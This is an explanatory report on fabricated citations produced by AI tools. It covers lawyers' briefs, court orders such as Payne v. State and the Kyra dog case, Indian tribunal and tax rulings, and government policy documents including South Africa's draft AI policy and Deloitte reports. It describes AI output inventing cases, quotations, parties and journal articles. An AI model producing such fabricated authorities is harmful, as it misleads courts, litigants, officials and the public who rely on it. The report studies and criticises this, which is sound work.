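The other side pointed out the invented cases each time. The lawyer ignored the first warning. After the second he called the citations "an innocent and inadvertent mistake", and after the third he filed a reply that did not mention the problem. Less than three weeks before the oral argument, he filed a notice blaming AI research tools for the false citations and saying that he now had "verification protocols". He later admitted in court that he had used AI to prepare the notice as well. It attributed to *People v. Miller*, a real case, two phrases that appear in a rule of evidence but not in *Miller*. The court ordered him to personally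 pay the defendant's costs of the appeal.

Ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation, because the notice describes the risk accurately. In each of these cases, someone had already written the argument and then needed authority to support it. A lawyer who asks an AI tool to replace a fake case is making much the same request that produced it. The safer way to correct a brief is to read the real decisions first and drop any argument they do not support.

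### How many cases have courts recorded?

Charlotin's database is the best available guide to the scale of the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Earlier totals appear on Charlotin's page, in eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and in Vaquill AI's analysis.

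| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Some of this growth reflects better searching, since Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025. eDiscovery Today doubts that searching explains much of it, because better searching would also have turned up many decisions from 2023 and 2024, yet about 90% of the 712 decisions in the December 2025 total dated from 2025. The argument is reasonable, though judges in 2023 may also have been slower to recognise AI fabrications and write about them. Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October 2026 and counted the US entries that involved lawyers: four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point.

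The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Lawyers still use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

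However, the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 cases from before 2026. The database had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so about 230 of the older ones must have been added later. Another 86 cases would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the current figure for the first, although the first may grow too. A real decline is plausible, given how much search has reduced false references in tests, but confirming it will take some months.

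Most US entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI counted 885 entries with self-represented litigants and 587 with lawyers, and the proportion was nearly the same a year earlier. No lawyer signs a self-represented litigant's filing, so the opponent or the judge is the first person likely to check it.

### What the database misses

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, uses broader criteria but covers only the UK, and had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October 2026.

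An invented case never enters the database if nobody looks it up, if a colleague removes it before filing, or if the lawyer withdraws it before the judge writes about it. Robert notes that coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The number of entries also differs from the number of invented cases, because *Mata* is a single entry with several fake decisions and a brief like Renfer's can qualify without any.

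The false citations that nobody catches are unlikely to be a random sample. Opposing lawyers found the ones in *Mata*, *Leiske* and *Barber*. The judge in *Fivehouse* noted that some clients cannot afford to have a lawyer check every case the other side cites, and that some judges lack the time to do it for them. A false citation therefore probably has the best chance of going unnoticed when the opponent is poor, has no lawyer or does not respond. Some false citations end up in judges' own orders.

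Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, but his database is not enough to tell, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI or how many of those contain false citations that no court has noticed.

### Which lawyers do courts catch?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the database to study the lawyers involved. She took the US entries up to 7 October 2025, left out self-represented litigants and expert witnesses, and read the court orders for the remaining 114 cases. She then looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms and government offices.

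| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

So 90 per cent were solo practices or small firms. Both *Lacey* firms are among the 11 larger ones. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family disputes. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared more than once and together accounted for 12 of the cases.

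Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices turn to AI because they are overworked and have little support. The figures fit that explanation, but they do not show that these lawyers are more careless than others, because she does not compare their 90% share of the list with the share of court work that small practices handle. If small practices file most of the briefs in the kinds of case she studied, they would make up most of the list even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate.

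Detection could also affect the result. Large firms are more likely to have staff who check citations and catch mistakes before the court sees them. The gap between plaintiffs and defendants may arise partly because the defendants in such suits are often companies and insurers, which can usually pay lawyers to look up every case the plaintiff cites. The two findings may also overlap, since small firms often represent plaintiffs. Pfefferkorn did not break down firm size by side, so her figures cannot separate these explanations.

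There is even less data on which tools were involved. Only 34 of the 114 cases named one, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI products came next, with six. A year later, Vaquill AI found that 117 of 587 US lawyer entries named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may reflect how many lawyers use it. A firm that banned ChatGPT and allowed only legal research products would still need someone to open each cited case before signing a filing.

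## How do invented authorities get into judges' and officials' decisions?

An invented case can get into a court's decision in two main ways. A lawyer may include it in a proposed order that the judge then signs, or someone on the judge's staff may pick it up from an AI tool used for research or drafting. Either way, the false case becomes part of the court's own reasons, so other lawyers have more cause to trust it than if it had appeared only in a brief.

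In many courts, judges routinely announce the result of a dispute and then ask one of the lawyers, often on the winning side, to draft a proposed order. In *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy calls this "pretty common in some trial court proceedings". The practice saves judges a great deal of writing, but it lets an advocate choose the authorities that the court will cite.

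### *Payne v. State*

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia traced false citations from an AI-drafted brief to a signed order and then to an appeal. Payne had received a life sentence plus 13 years for killing Kenneth Herring, a driver she had chased after a hit-and-run, and for related crimes. She asked the trial court in Clayton County for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, opposed the request. She used AI software to draft the State's briefs and did not check the cases it supplied.

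The trial court denied Payne's request in an order dated 12 September 2025. Leslie had largely prepared the order too, again with AI software, and it included false cases from her briefs. Payne appealed, and in December Leslie filed a brief in the Supreme Court of Georgia with more false citations.

The trial judge or Payne's lawyers could have found the problem by looking up the cases in the briefs or the draft order, but the opinion does not record any objection from the lawyers. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the oral argument on 18 March 2026 began with the merits of the appeal, including whether Payne's trial lawyer had been ineffective. Then the justices brought up the citations themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DA's office given 10 days to explain made-up case law* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels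 Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases did not exist. At least five more did not support the point made, and three quotations were invented.

Leslie replied that she did not believe the false citations had been in the version she submitted, and that the order "was revised". The court pointed out that her own briefs had cited the same cases. Two days later it ordered her to explain nine of the citations in writing, and on 27 March she acknowledged under oath that she had used AI for both the briefs and the proposed order.

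Someone may well have revised the order. Law&Crime reports that the State's draft was 37 pages long and the signed version was 33. Formatting could explain the difference, but if the judge's office cut four pages, someone there worked through the text without looking up the cases.

The court's count of nine was too low. Leslie listed 12 more cases from her trial-court briefs that did not support what she had cited them for. The justices found that one of these, *Bryant v. State*, appeared not to exist and was also in the signed order. They then found another bad citation, *Hamm v. State*, in both the briefs and the order, which Leslie had missed even though she was under orders to account for the bad citations. The order therefore contained at least 11 false or unsupported citations. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her December brief.

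The justices vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. They suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices objected to admonishing the office, reasoning that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff. The trial judge had presumably relied on the prosecutors similarly. The justices did not directly criticise the judge in their opinion, but they strongly encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, since AI may have helped to write them.

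Nobody has shown that the false citations changed the outcome, and the trial court could lawfully deny Payne's request again. But the justices did not rule on her arguments about the conviction, and she must wait for a second ruling on the same request before she can raise them again.

### Other orders that lawyers drafted

In an earlier Georgia case, it is less certain how invented cases got into the court's decision. Sufyan Esaam had obtained a divorce from Nimat Shahid through service by publication, which means printing a notice when a spouse cannot be found to receive the papers. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, citing two cases that do not exist.

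Writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) noted that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request. The order also "purports to have been prepared" by Lynch. Presumably she copied them from her response into a proposed order, which the judge signed. But Watkins made no finding on "who (or what)" had inserted them, because the appeals court corrects legal errors and cannot take evidence on disputed facts. The justices in *Payne* could be more definite because they had ordered the prosecutor to explain herself and received a sworn admission.

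Shahid told the appeals court about the two fictitious cases. Lynch did not address them, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were invented or irrelevant. One was a non-existent case she cited to support making Shahid pay her fees. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, and ordered a new hearing.

The false cases may have saved Shahid's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the trial-court hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the judge ruled correctly. Watkins held that Shahid had overcome the presumption by showing that neither case cited in the order existed.

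On 10 June 2026, five weeks after *Payne*, the same appeals court ruled on another such order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant* (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted an order that misquoted real cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one invented case. The trial judge almost certainly signed the order before the *Payne* decision, so it does not show that judges ignored the warning in *Payne*. Three such appeals in one state in under a year suggest that the problem is not isolated. By July, at least one Georgia trial judge had made rules for certifying the citations in proposed orders (Emadi, 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

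In these Georgia cases, the lawyer who drafted the order was on the winning side. In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, the loser's lawyer drafted it and included the winner's false cases. The California Court of Appeal, in *Joan Pablo Torres Campos v. Leslie Ann Munoz* (2026), reconstructed how they got there:

1. A friend sent Leslie Munoz a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger called "Sassafras Patterdale". It described *Marriage of Twigg* as a "watershed" ruling of the California Supreme Court from 1984. No such case exists.
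2. Munoz's cousin and lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited *Twigg* in a letter to the other side, along with *Marriage of Teegarden*. A real case has the second name, but it has a different citation and concerns a sick husband's right to support.
3. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the family court. Her former partner, Joan Torres, filed a reply that did not question it.
4. After a hearing, a court commissioner acting as judge refused Torres's request to share the dog and told his lawyer to write the order. She cited both false cases, and the commissioner approved her draft as a correct record of the ruling.
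5. Bonar cited both cases again in the appeals court.

The hearing has no transcript, so nobody can tell whether the commissioner mentioned the cases aloud. Torres's lawyer may have written down what she heard, or she may have taken the citations from papers from Munoz's side.

When Torres's side finally told the appeals court that the cases were invented, Bonar insisted that they were "valid, published precedents". She added two more references and a decision date for *Twigg*, all of them false, and later conceded that they might have come from AI. She said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's official record. That is hard to accept, because she had cited *Twigg* before any court did. But a lawyer new to the case could easily have made the same assumption about a signed order. False cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal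 documents, a process that Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another division of the same appeals court, aptly calls "citation laundering" in an article of that title.

The court fined Bonar $5,000 but left the order on Kyra in force, even though the only two cases behind it were fictional. It agreed that relying on them was an error, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations.

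### When the judge's staff use AI

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings on the same day. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both whether anyone had used AI. In October they sent letters with their answers to the office that administers the federal courts, to be forwarded to him.

On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company they accused of lying about a product. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors that CorMedix's lawyers found. Neals's opinion gave the wrong outcome for three cases, all of which the court had dismissed. It also contained quotations that were not in the decisions cited for them, and quoted the company's chief executive as saying something that the shareholders had never alleged.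 These errors are mostly misattributions. All three wrong outcomes turned defeats for shareholders into support for letting the CorMedix suit continue.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers banned this, but he had only told staff about the ban orally. Someone then mistakenly entered the draft decision on the court's public docket before it had gone through the usual reviews, which include citation-checking software.

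The opinion was public for about three weeks, and other lawyers started using it in that time. Shareholders were suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same federal district, and their lawyers submitted the CorMedix opinion as supplemental authority, meaning a new ruling that a party sends to the judge while a decision is pending. Lawyers at Cooley then pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the filing.

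This second case may be why the errors came out so soon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) prints part of the letter that CorMedix's lawyers sent Neals on 22 July. They told him that the Outlook parties were already arguing about the errors and that they were not asking him to reconsider his decision. He withdrew it the next day. He issued a new version on 19 August, according to Konnath's *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion* (2025).

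In the other withdrawn ruling, the AI tool seems to have invented facts as well as law. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The federal appeals court for the region later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and quoted four phrases that are not in the law (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The order also cited sworn statements from four people who, the appeals judges thought, "may not even exist".

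Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draw together public information from the case's docket. He also blamed the release of an early, unreviewed draft. His letter closely resembles Neals's, and both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges may have had the same adviser. What the public knows about events inside both chambers comes largely from the judges themselves, though the similarity does not make either account untrue.

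Both sides in the Mississippi case noticed the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune, and the state's lawyers asked for a correction within two days. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a version that still carried the original date. The new version cited a nonexistent decision of another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation the same month, but Wingate did not mention it in his October letter, which discussed only the errors that the state's lawyers had raised. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists those errors but not the false case.

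The false case left in the replacement order makes the "early draft" explanation less reassuring. If the replacement was the finished order, the chambers' normal review had missed an invented case. If it was the same draft with the listed errors removed, nobody had done the full review even after the complaint. Wingate has since had a second clerk review every draft and attach printed copies of all cited cases.

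On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had later issued and moved the case to another judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors" and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. Its judges could compare the two versions of the July order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy of the original to a later motion. Wingate had removed the original from public view, as Neals had done with his, so that nobody would rely on it. Removing a bad ruling protects later readers but makes the error harder to study.

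### Tribunals and tax officials in India

The same problem has arisen in India, both in the ordinary courts and in bodies outside them. In a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh, a trial court had appointed a commissioner to record the physical features of the land. The defendants objected to the commissioner's report, and the court rejected their objections, relying on four precedents. *Indian courts have an AI problem* names the precedents and reports that the state's High Court recognised all four as AI-generated. The High Court issued a caution, but it decided the matter on its merits and upheld the trial court's decision.

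The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view, saying that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*). At that stage the court seemed to treat the trial court as the source of the fake judgments. Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) later reported that a litigant had cited them. If so, the judge accepted false cases from a party's argument, which can happen even when nobody gives the judge a proposed order.

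False authorities got through two levels of decision-making in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), an insolvency case decided by the Supreme Court of India. A bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. In August 2024 a tribunal in Mumbai let the case go ahead, citing six authorities for its view that the guarantee had survived a corporate reorganisation. Three of the citations did not exist. Two referred to real decisions but came with invented paragraphs. The last gave a real reference with the wrong case name and an invented paragraph.

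A year later the appellate tribunal listed all six cases in its own decision and dismissed the appeal, apparently without looking any of them up. A lawyer for one of Essel's suspended directors told the Supreme Court that the cases were false, and nobody disputed it. The bank said in a sworn statement that its lawyers had never cited them and that the Mumbai tribunal had found them through its own research. If that is right, neither side had a chance to challenge the cases before that tribunal relied on them.

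The Supreme Court set both decisions aside in July 2026. It held that a ruling based on hallucinated material is "no decision" at all, even if the material had only an indirect bearing on the result. This rule is much stricter than California's. The court applied it even though the appellate tribunal also had a genuine reason for its ruling, a clause under which the guarantee would survive a merger.

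Officials who decide individual cases can make the same mistake without any lawyer involved. In March 2025 an officer of India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxes remotely, issued an assessment against the company KMG Wires. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* reports that the tax demand was ₹27.91 crore (about 279 million rupees) and that the officer had relied on three rulings that did not exist.

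The company went to the Bombay High Court. According to the summary in *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC*, the tax department admitted that some of the judgments were not real, and the officer had also ignored a supplier's reply. In October 2025, the court cancelled the assessment, the demand and a penalty notice, and told the officer to start again. It warned that officials with judge-like powers should not rely on AI results without checking them. A tax assessment takes effect without a hearing before a judge, so the taxpayer may be the first person outside the department to see what it relies on, and must then pay to challenge it in court.

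### Who found the errors?

| Decision | Who exposed the false material |
|---|---|
| *Payne* order | The justices hearing the appeal |
| *Shahid* order | The losing party, on appeal |
| Order about Kyra the dog | The losing party, on appeal, after his own lawyer had drafted it |
| CorMedix opinion | Lawyers in the Outlook case, then CorMedix's lawyers |
| Wingate's order | Both sides' lawyers for the invented parties, a news site for the invented case |
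| Andhra Pradesh ruling | The losing defendants, in the High Court |
| Essel insolvency ruling | A lawyer for the losing side, at the second appeal |

None of the judges who issued these decisions found the false material before someone else did. In most cases, the person who exposed it had just lost and wanted the decision overturned. This is partly because a judge who deletes a false citation from a draft leaves no trace. The list therefore cannot show how often judges catch these errors before signing, or what share of signed orders contain them.

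Shahid's case does show how much the discovery of false citations depends on someone challenging the decision. She had to learn of a divorce granted in her absence, ask the court to reopen it, lose, and then persuade an appeals court to hear a case it was free to refuse. Many people would have given up sooner. The winner has little reason to look for false cases in a favourable order, and a loser who cannot afford an appeal gains nothing by finding them. When the other side never appears, the judge may be the only person to read the winner's draft before it becomes an order. The risk in such cases is somewhat limited because many uncontested orders are standard forms that cite little or no law.

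Appeals do not reliably catch invented authorities either. The appellate tribunal in the Essel case repeated material it should have reviewed, and neither side had mentioned the problem when *Payne* reached oral argument in a state's highest court. Appeals also take time. The *Payne* order was six months old when the justices raised its citations, and the Essel ruling stood for 22 months.

Courts do not agree on how much checking judges should do. The California judges called it imperative for both the court and the parties to verify the citations in every order. India's Supreme Court called it a serious lapse for a judge to rely on fake material, but also wrote of the "hardship" of making courts authenticate every judgment that lawyers cite. That concern is reasonable for briefs, which can cite dozens of cases that never affect the result. It is weaker for a proposed order, because the judge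 is about to adopt its contents and usually has far fewer citations to look up, and it does not excuse courts from checking cases their own staff found.

Measuring the problem would require checking every citation in a random sample of signed orders, including orders that nobody appealed. This would be slow for trial courts, because many of their orders never reach the databases that lawyers search.

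## How do invented references get into government policy documents?

More people handle a policy document than a court filing, but usually none of them wants to prove it wrong. An official or consultant writes it, managers and ministers argue over the proposals, and nobody reads the reference list. South Africa's draft policy on artificial intelligence is an unusually well-documented example because Parliament made the responsible minister and his officials explain what had happened.

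### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is an 86-page plan for new AI regulators, training and public services. Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026. The government published it on 10 April in the Government Gazette, its official journal, and invited comments until 10 June.

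On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy were fictitious. The editors of three journals confirmed to News24 that they had never published the articles cited, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One had raised problems with the draft in a letter to the minister, Solly Malatsi, the day before the News24 story appeared.

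Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A minister announced Cabinet's approval on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and ITWeb (2026) reports that the notice cancelling the draft appeared in the Gazette on 12 June. By then the deadline for comments had passed.

Before publication, the draft had been through the drafting team, the department's internal review, consultations with other parts of government, the minister's office and Cabinet. The department's acting director-general put his name to the foreword, and Malatsi signed the notice inviting comments. The draft describes the process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based".

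Malatsi has been fairly open about what these reviews missed. He told a parliamentary committee on 26 May that his office had not verified each reference, ITWeb reports. In September he said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which became the title of Whitehead (2026). He also called his feedback on the policy "very, very robust" from the first draft onwards, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Both statements can be true if his office read the proposals closely but never looked at the list of sources, which starts on page 79.

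He also told the committee that nobody had disclosed the use of AI or warned him that some references were unverified, and that the department had no system for catching either omission. This explains why nobody was suspicious, but people can check references without being suspicious. News24 could establish that articles were false by asking the journals, without knowing how the references had been produced.

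### What was in the reference list?

The six false articles make up 9% of the 67 entries, but this understates how common they were among the published works. Twenty-eight of the entries are submissions that companies, public bodies and individuals sent in about an earlier policy framework. The false articles make up 15% of the other 39.

The three articles that the journals disowned look very much alike:

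| Title | Supposed authors | Journal named |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability" | Burman and Sewpersadh | *South African Journal of Philosophy* |
| "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa" | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh | *AI & Society* |
| "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa" | Smith and Mahomed | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* |

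All three have a volume, issue and page numbers, but no DOI or web address. Four more journal articles in the list, also about AI law or ethics in South Africa or Africa, follow the same pattern. This does not prove they are fake, because some real articles have no DOI. But most of the other journal articles in the list do have one, so a reviewer with ten minutes could sensibly have checked these seven first.

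There are other signs that nobody checked the reference list. One entry combines a 2022 Human Rights Watch publication with a 2024 IT-Online article. A footnote about the "futures triangle", a planning method used in the draft, cites a 2008 article by Inayatullah, but the list instead has a 2023 article by the same author.

### Where did the false references come from?

In his withdrawal statement, Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". A month later, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. But she said the references came from a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background for the draft.

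The committee's chair asked whether this meant that false references from Chile had entered South Africa's national policy. According to Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* (2026), Jordan-Dyani replied that the question was part of the investigation.

The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because all three disowned articles have South Africa in their titles and one names a South African journal. There would be little reason to cite them in a Chilean policy document. An AI tool might have adapted Chilean references to South Africa while translating or editing, since models do change references when asked to rework a text. This is a guess, but it would fit both of the department's statements. It would also mean that the false references arose in South Africa, whatever the Chilean original contained.

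### The inquiry and the new draft

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the investigation was in its final stages and that she intended to finish the process within 60 days. In mid-June, ITWeb still described the investigation as under way. Some members of the committee worried that the two suspended officials were scapegoats, because many other people had handled the document. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

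He appointed seven outside experts to review the policy without pay, while the department remained responsible for drafting it. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, their tasks include recommending "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations". Lawyers have got into trouble by keeping an argument and looking for new authority to support it. The experts are more likely to avoid that mistake because they must also assess whether each position is sound and may recommend removing it.

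The department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that by late October the date had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest. Six false references, or the failure to check them, will therefore have delayed the country's AI policy by close to a year.

### The second South African case

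On 30 April, four days after Malatsi's announcement, South Africa's home affairs department began suspending two senior officials over false references in another Cabinet-approved policy, the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that News24 had again alerted the department. News24 found that 102 of the 148 references were hallucinated, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026).

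About two-thirds of the white paper's reference list was apparently false, a much worse failure than the AI policy's, but the government kept the white paper. The Department of Home Affairs explained in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that the text did not cite any of the references. Someone seemed to have generated the list and attached it afterwards. The department withdrew the list and maintained that the text still accurately reflected government policy.

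If this account is right, the false references entered the document after the drafting, and possibly after much of the review, so a check of an earlier version would have missed them. Someone needs to check the version that goes to Cabinet, including anything added at the last moment to make it look complete.

### Cases from other governments

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven studies cited in the document did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as the first author of one, said she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government published a version with different references. Officials did not say whether anyone had used AI. The Washington Post inferred that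 someone had, because some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's tools leave behind.

The consultancy Deloitte wrote two other reports with false references. Australia's employment department paid about A$440,000 for one of them, a review of the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. In 2025 Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report credited a law professor he knew of with a book on a subject outside her field. That book and several other cited works did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report in October 2025, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

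In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a plan to staff its health service, for which it paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. In November The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte stood by its recommendations. It denied that AI had written the plan but admitted using AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations.

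By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. ENISA acknowledged using AI for minor editing. These errors may be less serious than invented sources, because a model can make a footnote incorrect by rewriting the web address of a real page and breaking the link. The 26 incorrect footnotes are therefore not directly comparable with the six false articles in South Africa's AI policy.

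| Document | Drafted by | Cleared by | Errors exposed by | What changed | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Department officials | Minister's office, Cabinet | News24 | Whole draft withdrawn | Admitted for editing, inferred for the references |
| South African immigration white paper | Department officials | Cabinet | News24 | Reference list withdrawn, text kept | Inferred |
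| "Make America Healthy Again" report | US federal commission | The commission | NOTUS | References replaced | Inferred |
| Australian welfare review | Deloitte | Employment department | Christopher Rudge | Report corrected, fee partly repaid | Admitted in the corrected version |
| Newfoundland health staffing plan | Deloitte | Provincial government | The Independent | Deloitte promised corrections | Admitted for some citations |
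| ENISA threat report | ENISA | ENISA | German university researchers | ENISA acknowledged errors | Admitted for minor editing |

Outsiders exposed the errors in every one of these documents, which shows that several governments had no final check good enough to catch references that a reporter or academic could disprove in a few hours. As with judges, the list doesn't show how often officials find a false reference and delete it before publication.

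### What do contractors add to the problem?

Hiring a consultancy adds another hand-off like the one that went wrong in *Lacey*. The firm knows which tools its staff used, but the government department that publishes the report may not. The department may also assume that its large fee covered checking the references, and checking them again would defeat part of the purpose of hiring the firm. If the firm is well known, its name and the government's both make the report look authoritative.

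In the Australian case, the first published version of Deloitte's report did not mention AI. The corrected version stated that the department had licensed the AI tools and hosted them on its own systems. So even a client that supplies the tools can publish a report without telling readers about them, and perhaps without any reviewer connecting them with the references.

Contractors can lose money over invented references, but only if the client discovers them, and Deloitte refunded less than a quarter of its fee for the Australian report. A department that wanted more protection could ask for a copy of every cited source along with the report, so that someone at the firm would have to find each one.

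Invented references can also get into policy documents without contractors, since officials appear to have drafted both South African documents themselves. Malatsi admitted to the committee that his department lacked the expertise to lead policy on such a fast-moving subject. People writing outside their expertise are less likely to notice that a cited article does not exist. Rudge caught the invented book because he knew the field and the supposed author.

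### Why did the reviewers not look?

No opposing lawyer checks a policy document's references, and its critics mostly want to change the proposals. A bank that dislikes a draft rule, for example, will argue about the rule's cost. It would gain little by showing that a philosophy article in the bibliography does not exist, unless it wanted to stop the whole policy.

Officials inside government also review a draft for their own concerns. A finance ministry looks at spending, a justice ministry at legal powers, and Cabinet at whether the government wants the policy. These reviews can all be thorough and still miss every false reference, so adding more of the same kind would not help much.

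Public comment gave outsiders a chance to find the errors in South Africa's AI policy while it was still a draft. The draft had been public for two weeks when Article One wrote to the minister. The Newfoundland plan was a finished document and had been public for six months when The Independent reported on it. Publishing drafts with their sources therefore seems worthwhile, even though few commenters will check the references.

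Journalists and academics do some of the checking that an opposing lawyer would do in court, but they choose which documents to check. Imaginary articles cited in a government's AI policy make an excellent news story, while those in a fisheries plan or a municipal housing strategy would attract much less interest. In *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references*, McLeod (2026) points out that the second South African case came to light within days of the first. Perhaps News24 had started looking at other documents. If so, the discovery of two cases in a week is better evidence of where reporters were looking than of a sudden increase in false references.

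### Did the conclusions depend on the false references?

Governments and consultancies caught with false references tend to reply that the substance of the document is unaffected. The US health department said this about the "Make America Healthy Again" report, and Deloitte and South Africa's home affairs department said the same about their own documents. The claim is sometimes right, and it can be tested.

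One can start by checking where the text uses the source. If it never does, as the home affairs department says of its white paper, the source probably did not support any particular conclusion. The text might still contain errors from AI, but the reference list would not have caused them.

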